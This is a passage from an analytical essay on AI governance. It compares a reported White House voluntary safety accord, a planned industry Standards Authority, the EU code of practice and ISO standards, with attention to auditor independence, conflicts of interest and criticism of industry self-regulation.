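The two companies' absence matters more now that the accord has deadlines. Both build their own models and sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, but the December announcement covers neither company. In this respect, the accord is narrower than the 2023 White House commitments.

### Did a larger group mean weaker terms?

In several ways the accord requires less than the three companies had reportedly planned for the Authority. It has no common rules for reporting incidents and no scheme for certifying auditors. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals may learn nothing from the audits. A better-run company is safer for everyone, but an audit report that stays inside the company isn't much of a shared good. The accord's promise to hold regular meetings on standards is the part most likely to produce a shared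 good.

Suppose three developers would each accept eight weeks of outside auditing a year, and three others would accept no more than three. A rule that all six will sign can require only three weeks each, or 18 in total, while a rule for the first three alone can require eight each, or 24. But the wider rule is a minimum, so if the first three still do eight weeks and the others do three, the total is 33. The wider rule does harm only if the first three cut back to the minimum or abandon a stricter rule of their own.

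The first hasn't happened so far. Anthropic brought in evaluators from METR after signing the accord, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, although it kept considerable control over what they saw. The second is still possible. The Authority hadn't appeared by early December, and company lawyers now have another agreement to cite when asked what the industry is doing.

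The group also gained valuable members. In the earlier adoption example, improving the most careless firm reduced total risk far more than improving five careful ones. Meta and xAI both had D grades in the 2025 index, so a real outside audit at either might do more good than an extra one at Anthropic. Accepting weaker terms in the accord will have been worthwhile if those audits are serious.

The accord's terms may be weaker for reasons other than the number of signers. The administration wanted light regulation whoever signed, and Zuckerberg, who reportedly wrote the first draft, had already argued for it. The comparison is also between a signed text and a plan, which could easily have become weaker before anybody signed it. The accord even requires an independent board committee, which the reports on the Authority don't mention.

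### A code with a thousand participants

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came from a much broader process, which began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote three drafts before the final version. The European Commission published that version on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the process began and ten weeks after the official deadline. The accord reportedly took about a week to go from a dinner conversation to six signatures.

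The slower process produced much more detail. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, test its models for severe risks, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, let independent outsiders evaluate its models. Smaller companies can comply in simpler ways. The code covers most of what the three American companies reportedly want from the Authority, but it does not provide for certifying auditors.

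About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to implement. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

The code is voluntary, but it gives companies that sign a simpler way to show that they obey the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Companies that refuse must show it by other means. The Act provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This kind of legal pressure seems to influence companies that don't act on a promise alone. Mistral signed the Seoul pledge and had published no framework by late 2025, but it also signed the code, which requires one. xAI, which had missed its Seoul deadline,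 accepted the code's safety chapter within weeks of its publication.

Companies with the most at stake keep their influence even in a broad process. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the big developers had their own workshops with the code's drafters, while most other participants had far less access. The drafters had a good reason to consult developers closely, since only the developers knew which tests were practical. But a company with a team of lawyers can also follow every clause, which a thousand participants with small stakes can't do. Intense demanders have the same advantage in American party politics.

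| | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the text | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Reportedly Meta's chief, with help from Nvidia's chief and officials | Independent experts, after consulting nearly 1,000 participants |
| Time to reach a text | None published after more than four months | About a week | Just over nine months |
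| Companies involved | Three founders; other members undecided | Six | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta |
| Who examines the models | Outside testers and certified auditors | An auditor that each company hires | The company, usually with outside evaluators |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Not settled | None | Possible fines under the AI Act |

The comparison favours small groups less clearly than the theory might suggest. Three concerned companies should be able to agree on a text faster than a thousand participants, but the thousand had a legal deadline and officials whose job was to meet it. The three companies spent part of the summer waiting for a government that decided not to act. The difference in the last row probably matters more than the number of participants.

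### Formal standards bodies

Formal standards bodies are broader still and usually slower. National delegations negotiate the text of an international standard through several rounds of comments and votes. This often takes about three years, in which time a developer can release several generations of models. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

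The best-known result so far is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have obtained certificates for some of their services. Organisations of any size that use AI can adopt it, which is an advantage over a group open only to frontier developers.

However, the standard has the same weakness that Responsible Care had after the chemical industry brought in outside auditors. The auditor checks that a company has a system for identifying and managing risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Companies have probably adopted it readily because many business customers like to see a certificate and because it doesn't require them to hold back a product. Responsible Care certification had no detectable effect on chemical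 emissions or accidents, so an AI company's certificate is weak evidence that its models are safe.

Formal bodies may be more useful later. Vocabulary, incident forms and auditor qualifications change more slowly than tests of what models can do, and almost everyone gains from using the same ones. A small group could draft these, try them out and pass them to a formal body, which would give other companies and countries a say before they were widely used.

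### Who writes the rules

The sharpest criticism of the planned Authority has come from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. He accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is over "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere would have to live with rules it had no part in writing, although it and its larger rivals plainly have a commercial interest in weakening each other.

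Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by covering models based on what they can do, not who made them, so a small company with a harmless model would escape the cost. But the Authority would set the benchmarks itself, and a slight change in the threshold could bring in a competitor or leave one out. If the first round leaves out open-weight developers, they avoid the expense, but the founders will have written the rules by the time open-weight models are capable enough to be covered. Giving these developers seats on the drafting committee from the beginning would be a small concession by the founders.

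Government rules can exclude small companies too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration didn't plan to publish its own framework for frontier models, and that only a handful of companies had attended a briefing on it. The criteria for which models it covers could be secret. Smaller developers might well prefer a published standard from three competitors to a classified one from the government.

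A second criticism is that companies shouldn't police themselves at all. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it too. According to 李, someone who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

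The founders can reply that they asked for government involvement first. Hassabis wanted federal oversight and eventually compulsory tests, Amodei wanted a regulator that could block releases, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order that failed in May. Hassabis also argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive experts and computing power. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the three just want to avoid regulation. But they don't show that self-regulation will work without government backing, and in nuclear power and finance a government agency was always involved.

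Public opinion hasn't filled that gap. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of Americans were worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Yet Claims Journal thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. As often happens with diffuse concern, most voters agree, but few will choose a candidate on this issue. Meanwhile, a handful of executives can speak to the president by phone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Broad concern can produce binding rules, as it did in Europe, but the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

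### Who chooses the auditor

The accord doesn't define an independent auditor, which is its most obvious gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now checking, or give the auditor such a narrow task that it missed the main dangers. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and reports that state plainly what the auditor didn't examine. The gap is real, though her company sells such audits and would gain from strict rules on who may perform them.

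A qualified auditor can also have a financial reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks for a favourable result. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and believes that an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. Such a report would reduce its expected revenue from the developer by $2 million a year.

The planned Authority could help with both problems. Certifying auditors would exclude firms without the necessary skills. The Authority could also assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, so that no developer could drop an auditor for reporting bad news. Members would have to contribute to the fund by a fixed formula, because otherwise a large member could threaten the Authority's budget instead of the auditor's contract.

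The Authority would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, were both on the reported list of possible scientific advisers. Both have expertise the Authority would badly need, but METR would presumably want to be certified, and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board shouldn't help decide who may audit OpenAI. The simplest rule would keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations and give the final say on certification to people no developer employs or funds, though they may be hard to find in such a small field.
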